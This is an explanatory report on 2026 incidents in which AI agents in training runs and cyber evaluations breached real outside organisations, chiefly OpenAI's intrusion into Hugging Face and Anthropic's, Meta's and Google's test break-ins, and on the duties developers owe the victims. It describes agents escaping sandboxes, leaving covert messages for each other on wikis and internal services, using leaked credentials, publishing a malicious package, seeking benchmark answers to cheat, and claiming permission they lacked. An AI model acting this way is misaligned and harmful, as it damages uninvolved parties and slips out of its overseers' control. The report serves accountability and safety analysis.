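# What AI developers owe outside parties when they test and release models with network access

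## What are networked models, and who are the outside parties?

A networked model is an AI model that can reach a network or computer system through tools such as a browser, a command line or stored credentials (passwords and access keys). Developers build these models to do work that a chatbot can only describe, such as installing software, looking up figures on the web or probing a system for weaknesses. The same tools let a model affect outside parties, which are people or organisations that never agreed to deal with it and are not its developer, the evaluator testing it or the customer running it.

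What developers owe outside parties became a practical question in 2026. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged between July and September that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, described in its *Incident Report* (2026) how agents in one of its own evaluations acted against real people and organisations. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026). That figure covers only the notices sent by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The company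 was then still searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for further cases.

### From model to agent

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer surrounds it with code that turns some of that text into actions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines agents as systems that "accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world" and calls the surrounding code scaffolding. The scaffolding gives the model its standing instructions, its task and a list of tools. The model writes a request, such as a command to run or a page to open. The scaffolding passes the request to the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and this loop repeats over many steps. The model usually also writes out its intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought, which investigators can read afterwards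 if the developer has kept it. One model can run as hundreds of agents at once, each a separate copy with its own task.

A model's tools therefore determine which outside parties it can affect, and even ordinary tools give it a wide reach. In July 2026 Anthropic set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site, the model used a browser to fill in a form and submit a false tip about an unsolved murder, which required no hacking. The Associated Press reported that the tip was marked as spam and never went to the police.

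It is also hard to let an agent read the web while stopping it from writing there. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) describes OpenAI agents working on timed web-retrieval tasks in an environment that OpenAI meant to be read-only. The agents found that they could still post to DSEWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, and used it as a message board. Some older sites accept edits through unusual commands, which will get through a read-only rule that wasn't written to block them.

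### Sandboxes and their openings

Developers try to contain agents in sandboxes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that execute a model's actions, with limits on what code can run and whether it can affect anything outside.

Complete isolation is difficult because many tasks need something from outside the sandbox. Programming tasks depend on packages, bundles of ready-made code that programmers normally download from public registries. Research tasks need web pages. In its technical report on the July intrusion into Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models and datasets), OpenAI explains how it had tried to meet those needs without fully opening the sandbox. Each agent had a computer with a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. OpenAI set the network boundary separately and made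 it tighter for some workloads than for others. Packages came through an internal service so that sandboxes would not contact public registries directly. When a task required browsing, OpenAI could add a centrally controlled gateway to web content.

The package service, however, had its own internet access because it had to fetch the packages. Agents exploited flaws in it to send their own requests to the internet. The isolation was partial by design, and its strength depended on the security of one piece of shared software.

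A "sandboxed" model may thus have no route out, a narrow route through an intermediary, or a route that nobody knows about. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example of the last kind. It attributes the break-ins the company disclosed in July to a misconfiguration at an outside evaluator, and contrasts them with AISI's test, where the evaluator had given the model internet access on purpose. AISI wanted agents to be able to download tools and to work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. The owner of a breached server suffers the same breach either way, though the two cases raise different questions of fault.

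### Why evaluators switch the safeguards off

Most of the serious incidents of 2026 came from cyber evaluations, which test how well a model finds and exploits security weaknesses. A common format is the capture-the-flag challenge. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the evaluator makes up a scenario and tells the model that another machine on the network holds some secret information, called the flag. The model has to break in and retrieve it, and the instructions don't specify how.

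A model on general release runs behind safeguards, which include monitoring and classifiers (filters that recognise and block dangerous requests or actions). If these stayed on during a cyber evaluation, the score would partly measure the safeguards. Developers want to know what the model can do without them, both to judge how strong the safeguards must be before release and because anyone who gets round them will have access to those capabilities. AISI gives the same reason for testing without safeguards, saying that it wants to measure maximum capability.

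This is a sound reason, but the practice relies on the sandbox to prevent harm, because the evaluator tells the model to attack something and removes the safeguards that would normally interrupt an attack. Anthropic concedes that this is safe only with appropriate containment. When containment fails, the harm falls on someone who had no say in the test.

Switching off a model's safeguards leaves its safety training in place. The Claude models in Anthropic's three incidents still had this training, unlike the "helpful-only" versions that the company sometimes uses in tests. Evaluators had relied on the training to some extent. AISI did not tell its agents to keep to the simulated network when using the internet, or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that a model with safety training needed these instructions. AISI now considers this omission one of the factors that contributed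 to its incident.

### Four stages at which a model can reach outsiders

A model can first reach outside parties during training, well before release. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model attempt many tasks and rewards success, and many of those tasks use tools. On 13 May 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run could not find a protein database file it needed. It searched the Hugging Face website and tried to get the file with a Hugging Face user's access token, which was already publicly exposed. OpenAI records this as part of the background to the July intrusion. The task had nothing to do with hacking, so a developer that guards only its cyber evaluations would not have covered it.

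The next stage is internal evaluation, in which the developer's own staff measure a model. The Hugging Face intrusion began at this stage. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and only a small number of its staff used. A model can therefore harm outside parties even if nobody outside the developer knows it exists.

Organisations other than the developer, such as AISI and the company Irregular, also evaluate models. Irregular runs cyber evaluations for several developers, and its tests produced incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta models. OpenAI (2026) describes one in which the name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain. The models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access, and one of them exploited the real website. Responsibility is harder to place when another organisation does the testing,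 because the evaluator runs the machines while the developer supplies the model and agrees to lower its safeguards.

The last stage is use by customers. Safeguards are normally on and the agent works for somebody who chose to run it, but outsiders are still exposed. Ezell and colleagues discuss prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or an email redirects an agent, for example into sending private information to a stranger. That information may well concern people who have never used the agent. AISI found no clear indication outside testing of the kind of conduct seen in the 2026 tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both say the safeguards on their released models would have caught or blocked what happened, though each is judging its own products. The published reviews have also concentrated on training and testing (Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs), so the shortage of reports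 from customer use is weaker evidence of safety than it may look.

### Who the outside parties are

The most obvious outside party is the owner of a breached system, who may not know about the breach. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations, and the two that the company had reached by the end of July had not detected the activity.

Agents can also harm users whose leaked credentials they find. On 10 July an OpenAI agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they worked and posted them where other agents could use them. The users, or somebody handling their keys, had been careless, but that did not entitle anyone else to use the accounts. When someone else does use an account, the activity can at first look like the owner's.

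Outside parties also include the maintainers of open-source software, often volunteers, who review changes that strangers propose. During AISI's test, an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the agent did not breach any of the maintainer's systems, but the attempt took up the maintainer's attention and exploited the trust between strangers that open-source projects depend on.

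Sites that agents flood or write on suffer something closer to vandalism. A human moderator was already cleaning up DSEWiki by 2 June, and two weeks later agents made about 13,000 edits there in a week, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman list other places where investigators found traces of agents, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008 and the personal websites of two Polish tech workers. They judge the behaviour to fall short of hacking and to be in some ways nearer to spam, but cleaning it up still takes hours for a hobbyist with no security staff.

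Finally, an agent may read data about a person whose only connection to the incident is that an organisation kept a record about them on the breached computer. The nearest example is the most serious of Anthropic's three incidents, in which a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of data from a live system. Anthropic does not state whether those rows described individuals. After an OpenAI agent intruded into an Australian portal for Medicare statistics, the government said that the agent had accessed no personal information. People in this group depend on the developer to tell the organisation, and on the organisation to tell them.

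A single incident can affect several kinds of outside party. The Hugging Face incident affected the owner of the breached systems and users whose credentials the agents had used. One agent also copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

### No contract, and often no name

A customer harmed by an AI agent knows which company to complain to. The customer has an account, a contract with terms about liability and support, and usually some record of what the agent did, and can also stop using the agent. An outside party has no contract with the developer and no way to turn the agent off, and often cannot tell whose model was involved.

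Satter and Seetharaman report that investigators traced OpenAI's agents across small websites using fragmentary evidence. The investigators matched strings of text and usernames from one site to another, and in some cases followed internet addresses to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Such an address identifies the owner of the computers but not the customer using them. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts six of the affected wikis, said in September that OpenAI had not contacted him. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found failed attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada that were consistent with activity it had attributed to OpenAI's agents, but it could not confidently link the attempts to the company.

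Knowing the developer's name solves only part of the problem, because the developer holds the best evidence. Activity logs and chains of thought can show what an agent was doing and why. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents usually lack these records, because the databases rely on voluntary reports and the records may be sensitive.

### Five duties

The case for placing duties on developers is strong because outside parties can find out and negotiate so little on their own. This report covers five duties, whether or not the law in a given country already imposes them. If another organization runs the test, it shares these duties.

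1. To prevent: keep agents away from systems whose owners have not agreed to their presence, during training as well as in tests and in service.
2. To detect: notice quickly when prevention has failed. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of an alert, but the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, and the company found it in July.
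3. To tell: inform the affected party directly. Publishing an account without names does not do this, and neither does a report to a public authority that goes no further.
4. To repair or compensate: remove what the agent left behind, help to replace exposed credentials, and pay for losses, which may include a volunteer's time.
5. To let others check: give independent investigators enough access to test the developer's account. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days.

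Detection matters more than its place in the list suggests, because a developer cannot notify or compensate a party whose trouble it has never noticed. An outside investigator who sees only the incidents the developer found will also have difficulty judging how many it missed.

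## What happened at Hugging Face, and who was told when?

Hugging Face itself detected the July 2026 break-in, stopped it and announced it without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI told the company on 20 July, nine days after the agents first got into its production systems. Hugging Face published its reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI published its own in a technical report on 26 August, which covers events back to April.

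Hugging Face and OpenAI worked from different evidence. Hugging Face combined its own platform logs with logs it had retrieved from an outside computer the agents used as a base, according to the summary of its report that the security writer Bruce Schneier reprints in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had its own agents' logs and chains of thought.

The agents got out of OpenAI's sandbox through flaws in its package service and took over a third party's weakly protected cloud application. From there, they used specially made datasets to run commands inside Hugging Face and collect credentials for other systems.

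### May: notes between agents and other people's tokens

The package service was a copy of JFrog's Artifactory software that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Agents first wrote a file to it on 20 April. On 8 May an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet from documents on Google Drive, but it had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent tried to make the package service fetch the documents. It failed but left a file behind. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file wrote a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and began to leave their own. OpenAI had given them all the same login, so they did not have to break in to do this.

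The agent that used a Hugging Face user's exposed token on 13 May was looking for the same protein file. On 26 May agents found six exposed tokens belonging to Hugging Face users. In a little over an hour they wrote a file to a repository tied to one user's account, created a private dataset, set up two small applications on Hugging Face to relay their web requests, and applied for access to two restricted benchmark datasets. OpenAI describes that file as the earliest confirmed one that its agents wrote to an external platform. The agents did all this through OpenAI's web gateway.

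By then, other agents had reached the internet by exploiting the package service. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and some internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI does not mention any action that followed or say whether the team knew about the tokens. It has found no evidence that the events of 26 May are connected to the July intrusion, and says those events took place in an unrelated research workload.

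### The alert of 27 June and the outage

According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI began training a new experimental model on 11 June that it described as highly persistent. The model could reach the package service and read what earlier agents had left there. By late June, OpenAI was running agents through ExploitGym, a cyber evaluation of 898 tasks in which an agent must find a software flaw and build a working attack on it. On 26 June, ExploitGym agents gained administrator control of the package service and created an account that would let them keep that control.

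A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day because something was scanning the research network for open connections. The responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the package service to leave messages for each other and to reach other machines. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run.

That decision is more understandable than it looks in retrospect, because OpenAI had told these agents to hack, and hacking ordinarily involves scanning networks. By OpenAI's account, nothing in the alert suggested a victim outside the company. But the package service was not one of the agents' assigned targets, and the responders knew the agents were using it to get somewhere else.

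The run continued for another week, until the agents' traffic knocked the package service offline late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and software the agents had installed to run their own commands. They took the service down, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared login from new research workloads and blocked the routes the agents had used.

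OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July, one day after OpenAI's responders found the compromise. JFrog was the first outside party OpenAI told. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is routine in the software industry, and a security team that finds a flaw knows whom to contact and what to send. OpenAI describes no similar step at this point to find out whether the agents had affected anyone else.

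Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered, even though responders had identified it on 27 June. The repairs blocked the first few attempts to reach outside addresses, but at 00:06 UTC on 8 July an agent reached a public bug-tracking site. By that afternoon, agents had built a new message board, this time out of folder names. Those agents ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained while the old board and the old internet route were still in use.

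### The intrusion

On 9 July, agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, which rents out computing power, and began storing material in an account on a second platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They posted the 14 Hugging Face credentials on 10 July. Early on 11 July, a Saturday, a dataset that an agent had uploaded caused one of Hugging Face's production machines to return its internal settings, including credentials. Agents ran their first command on a production machine that afternoon. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrative access to several of Hugging Face's clusters, the groups of machines that run its services.

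Over the next day and a half the agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging platform. On 13 July they altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the company's software, but the change was never released. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists the last recorded action at 14:14 UTC that day, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access.

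Both companies concluded that the agents were trying to cheat. Hugging Face inferred from the logs that the agents expected it to host ExploitGym's solutions. OpenAI's evidence helps explain why they looked for them. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also unintentionally rewarded similar shortcuts in training. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to reach it, copied it and received a reward.

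Hugging Face's account starts at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. Much of this difference arises because Hugging Face included the agents' activity on the Modal customer's application before they reached its own systems. But Hugging Face's first entry is still six hours earlier than the first code execution that OpenAI records on that application. The early entries may be ordinary submissions to the application, which Hugging Face also logged.

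Hugging Face refers to "the agent", in the singular, and to it the activity looked like one campaign of about 17,600 actions. OpenAI describes many agents working on separate evaluation tasks. They used two models, the unreleased research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers but ran here with reduced safeguards. One GPT-5.6 agent repeated the break-in on a different Hugging Face machine.

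### What the agents reached

OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the machines that process datasets for display. The agents gained full control of at least one underlying server and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI describes the internal data they accessed as limited. That may be fair for what they read, but they had much broader access. OpenAI's own list of events includes production database credentials and dozens of keys to other companies' services.

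The agents accessed the content of only five Hugging Face datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or its relative CyberGym. According to the summary in Schneier, the only customer records they read were operational metadata about search queries. OpenAI's list of the private data includes a 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account, a smaller CyberGym archive and ten protected rows from a model-evaluation dataset. OpenAI does not say whether all of these belong to the five datasets.

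The agents left files in public Hugging Face repositories for other agents to collect, so some of what they took was for a time open to anybody. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, written by a threat-intelligence vendor, reports that the vendor's monitoring found two such repositories and retrieved 510 of the 544 files listed there, including some stolen files with their contents largely intact. The vendor has a service to sell, but OpenAI confirms that agents staged private data in public repositories and encrypted some of it. At least one company besides OpenAI and Hugging Face therefore obtained copies, and others may have too.

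### How the two companies found each other

Hugging Face published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, three days after the last recorded action. The company attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents but could not identify the model. It had reported the incident to law enforcement. It advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity, and promised to contact any affected parties directly as required.

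To investigate the attack, Hugging Face needed to submit large numbers of real attack commands to an AI model. The commercial models it tried first refused, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered this problem on 20 July, the day before OpenAI came forward publicly.

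OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Willison lists this contact under 16 July, but OpenAI's report puts it on the day after Hugging Face's announcement, and the later date is safer.

An attack on its own systems eventually alerted OpenAI. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity around the package service, where agents had recovered administrator access using material left over from the earlier attacks. These agents ran on another internal model. Over the next few hours, they took control of parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, three minutes after an agent had finally solved one of the assigned challenges. OpenAI did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face.

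The connection emerged on 20 July, after responders found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from the Organization 1 account and contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own breach. During its investigation, it had also found the Organization 1 account and the network name of OpenAI's package service.

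According to some press reports, Hugging Face told OpenAI about the breach. OpenAI says that it contacted Hugging Face first, learned from the reply that the credentials matched, and then told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably involved. The summary of Hugging Face's report does not cover these contacts, so the sequence rests mainly on OpenAI's account. That account is consistent with a remark by Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue, quoted in *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack* (Gokmen, 2026). Delangue wrote that the company had suspected a frontier lab (a developer of the most advanced models) because the agent was so sophisticated, but he did not claim that it had known which lab.

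OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July. Metz, in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, reported that the company called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and presented its findings as preliminary. In the version of the announcement carried by The Tribune's *OpenAI, Hugging Face tighten safeguards after AI model exploits vulnerabilities*, OpenAI said that its security team had detected the anomalous activity internally and that Hugging Face had independently detected the activity on its own systems. The technical report shows that OpenAI had caught a later attack on its own infrastructure, six days after the agents' last recorded action against Hugging Face, although readers could easily take OpenAI's statement to mean that both companies had caught the same break-in.

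OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July. It reported that the research model's workloads had been shut down by 23 July, and it ended all training and use of that model on 25 July. It had to shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July.

### The outsiders who were not Hugging Face

Organization 1 runs a platform where software developers store files. Agents found login details for one of its users in an archive of leaked text and used that person's account from 9 to 13 July to store stolen credentials and attack tools. OpenAI has found no evidence of effects on Organization 1 beyond the use of this account, though that use was itself a problem for the account's owner. OpenAI preserved the files and removed the public ones after 19 July.

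The Modal customer was running a CyberGym application that others could reach over the internet. Shivam, in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, compares the agents' use of it to turning an empty office into a temporary headquarters, although the customer was using this one. The agents had full control inside the customer's container (the walled-off space where the application ran), sent their traffic through it and connected it to Hugging Face's private network. An investigator who traced the attack only that far could have mistaken the customer for the attacker.

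Modal has confirmed that nobody compromised its own platform. It is less clear how well the customer had protected the application. OpenAI states that the application required no authentication, but its list of events mentions agents sharing an access key for it, and Willison refers to a weak key. This difference could affect an argument about fault.

It is also hard to say how many people's credentials the agents used. Adversa AI, a security vendor, says OpenAI counted four accounts on four services. The technical report lists 14 valid Hugging Face tokens found in July, in addition to the six found in May. OpenAI says the agents used some of the credentials they found, so the numbers may differ partly because the count of four includes only those used in the attack.

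OpenAI's report gives dates for telling JFrog and Hugging Face, but none for telling the Organization 1 user, the Modal customer or the people whose tokens the agents found. The first dated warning that could have reached the token owners is Hugging Face's general advice of 16 July. It came 51 days after some of them were affected on 26 May.

### Which sign should have led to a warning?

The delay that matters most for Hugging Face is the nine days from 11 to 20 July, but counting from other events gives very different figures. Adversa AI cites an early Reuters finding that a week passed between the agent's first escape attempt and OpenAI realising what was happening. The technical report has since dated the first known attempt, by an agent in a training run, to 8 May, 73 days before OpenAI told Hugging Face. The table counts the days from eight later events and adds what OpenAI's report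 indicates its staff knew at the time.

| Event | What OpenAI's staff knew at the time | Days until OpenAI told Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May: agent uses an exposed Hugging Face token | No sign that anybody knew | 68 |
| 26 May: agents write to Hugging Face with users' tokens | A team had seen disallowed internet access | 55 |
| 27 June: alert about network scanning | Responders knew of the message board | 23 |
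| 5 July: responders find the package service compromised | Responders knew agents had administrator control | 15 |
| 9 July: agents take over the Modal customer's application | No sign that anybody knew | 11 |
| 11 July: agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | No sign that anybody knew | 9 |
| 13 July: last recorded action at Hugging Face | No sign that anybody knew | 7 |
| 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | OpenAI knew of the breach, not of its own part | 3 |

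The events of 26 May alone would have justified a warning. Agents had used other people's tokens to write to Hugging Face and set up applications there, and somebody at OpenAI had already noticed agents on the internet where they should not have been. Following this up could have led OpenAI to the tokens. It could then have sent Hugging Face a short notice identifying the six exposed tokens, explaining that its agents had used them, and listing what the agents had created. Hugging Face could then have disabled the tokens and told their owners.

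Such a notice would probably not have prevented the July intrusion, which relied on other tokens and on weaknesses in Hugging Face's own software. But the users still had a claim to be told in May because of what had happened to their accounts that month. An earlier notice might also have shortened the confusion in July, because Hugging Face would have had a reason to call OpenAI as soon as it found AI agents in its systems.

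It is harder to argue that OpenAI should have warned Hugging Face on 27 June, because the alert concerned OpenAI's own network and nobody could have known which company the agents would turn to next. But OpenAI did have grounds to stop the run, and it had stronger grounds by 5 July, when agents had taken control of the service that was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI restarted the evaluations two days later. It could have first searched its records for contact with outside systems, and a thorough search would have had a good chance of finding what agents had done on 26 May. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

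On 16 July Hugging Face described a break-in through its datasets by a swarm of AI agents, apparently built on security-research tools. This gave OpenAI a new kind of reason to investigate, because it was running agents of that kind and had found less than two weeks earlier that they had taken over part of its own infrastructure. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether its data was safe, and ExploitGym kept running for two more days.

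## How did tests meant to be offline reach real companies?

OpenAI's 21 July announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own cyber evaluations for similar break-ins. Anthropic began on 23 July and halted all its cyber evaluations that day, after finding transcripts in which its model Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents. Anthropic reported on 30 July that it had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have gone online, and that Claude had broken into real organisations in six of them. In four of the six, Claude attacked the same organisation.

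All six incidents took place in test environments run by Irregular, the hired evaluator. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were online, so Claude, unlike OpenAI's agents, did not have to break out. Anthropic says neither company knew about the connection.

Anthropic's review used AI agents to search for relevant transcripts, and the agents overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident among them. It dated from January 2026, three months before the earliest case in the July report, and Anthropic disclosed it in September. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious.

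### Four break-ins

The most damaging incident began when Irregular invented a target company whose name was almost the same as a real company's. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get what it needed from the simulated target, searched beyond it and found the real company. The model took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data, and the September assessment makes clear that people were affected. In the most aggressive run, the model downloaded all the users' email addresses, retrieved chat histories and deleted a user's account. In its reasoning, the model referred to 433 users and described them as real.

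Opus 4.7 therefore knew it was inside a real company's systems. Because the name matched and the test machine could reach the company, it assumed the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic later paused the transcript at various points and asked the model whether it had permission. The model usually answered that it did, but when Anthropic asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that it had none.

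In another run, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. It set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so that the target would install it. Getting an account took much of the run, and at one point the model looked for money to pay for a phone number. The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages to inspect them. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the vendor's live database.

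Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the machines was in 2026. Anthropic tested this conclusion by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

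Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to write that it might be real, but its behaviour hardly changed. It gave up its original route for uploading the package only when it received an explicit message that the host was live on the public internet.

The third model was an internal research model whose assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for the target and ended up on the internet. It ran experiments to test whether what it saw was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application. Later it recognised the company as real and stopped.

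In July, Anthropic presented the model's stopping as an encouraging sign about its newer models, but the September replays make it look more like luck. The model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays that began at the point where it had originally stopped. Anthropic notes that a model with a small chance of stopping at each step might still stop eventually, but Anthropic does not know whether this one would have.

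In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It recognised that the task was impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into a stranger's machine, collected credentials, weakened the system's settings and read one person's personal information. Anthropic considers this the least worrying of the four incidents because the model tried to stop. It looks worse from the stranger's side, since a working exit might have prevented the break-in. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an approved way to end the task, the model always used it within four turns of finding its target gone.

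Anthropic changed its explanation after these findings. In July it had attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure, reasoning that the models believed they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. It now describes two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It still thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

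### The same fault at OpenAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI disclosed its own case on 4 August, after Irregular reported it to OpenAI on 29 July. The model had exploited a real website that shared a fictional target's name, and had also found and used credentials for operating the site.

Meta followed on 5 August. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. In its own statement, reported in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta acknowledged only that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service.

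Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Gemini guessed a password at a company with the same name as the fictional target. In other runs, it searched the web for the name, found other companies' credentials and used them.

| Developer | Model | When the break-ins happened | Organisations entered | When the developer went public |
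|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, a research model | January 2026 onwards | At least 4 | 30 July; September for the January case |
| OpenAI | Not named | Not given | 1 | 4 August |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | Not given | 1 | 5 August |
| Google | A version of Gemini | May 2026 | 3 | 18 September |

The table's counts add up to at least nine organisations, but some victims were probably counted more than once. All four developers had a model that attacked a real company or website sharing the fictional target's name, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, confirms that models from several customers attacked the same domain. Opus 4.7 found accounts there with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. If all four developers' models attacked the same company, the minimum falls to six, and that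 company was attacked by models from four developers it had never dealt with.

Google had known about the break-ins since late July but disclosed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), Google thought disclosure was unnecessary because the model had done no damage and had disconnected once it detected the mistake. Google likened the process to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. The comparison is weak because companies that run bug bounties have invited people to look. Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said that the model had "acted appropriately". Stopping was better than continuing, but Gemini had already gained access by guessing a password.

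### Who set up the network, and who was watching it?

Irregular ran the test environment, so it was in the best position to know whether the machines were online. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, and OpenAI blamed one in Irregular's test environment. Anthropic also cited a misconfiguration, but it wrote of "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" too, which suggests the two companies had not properly agreed how the test would work.

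Irregular's account supports this reading. The company says the internet access was unintentional, but argues that some realistic tests need controlled access. It now plans to document each test's setup with its customers to avoid misunderstandings. It has since cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests, according to an unnamed source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

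Irregular also chose the fictional name. It says that it usually checks such names against existing companies and websites but missed this one through "human oversight", and that the real domain was not widely known. It adds that new domains can appear after someone has designed a test. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objects that these are three different explanations and that Irregular does not specify which applies here. The distinction matters because one of Irregular's proposed remedies, rechecking names before each run, mainly helps if the real domain appeared after the test was designed.

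The name explains only part of what happened. Irregular attributes the problem to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic reports that its three July incidents and the January incident each came from a different one. The malicious package and the scan of 9,000 targets did not depend on the name, but all of the incidents involved the open connection.

The developers' prompts mattered as well as their safeguards. In its prompts, Anthropic told Claude something false about the internet and did not limit where it could look. Clearer instructions would have helped, but only partly. In replays, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the named systems came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A developer therefore can't rely on a prompt instruction in place of a closed network.

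In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) treats the company as responsible for more than its choice of contractor. The office also questions Meta's own containment and anomaly detection, and how it authorises reduced safeguards during tests.

Neither Irregular nor Anthropic noticed the intrusions as they happened. Irregular argues that they were hard to spot because it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and the logs are full of attacks that the models were asked to carry out. It also says that models left the test environment in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that this seemed like a problem to solve before offering the service.

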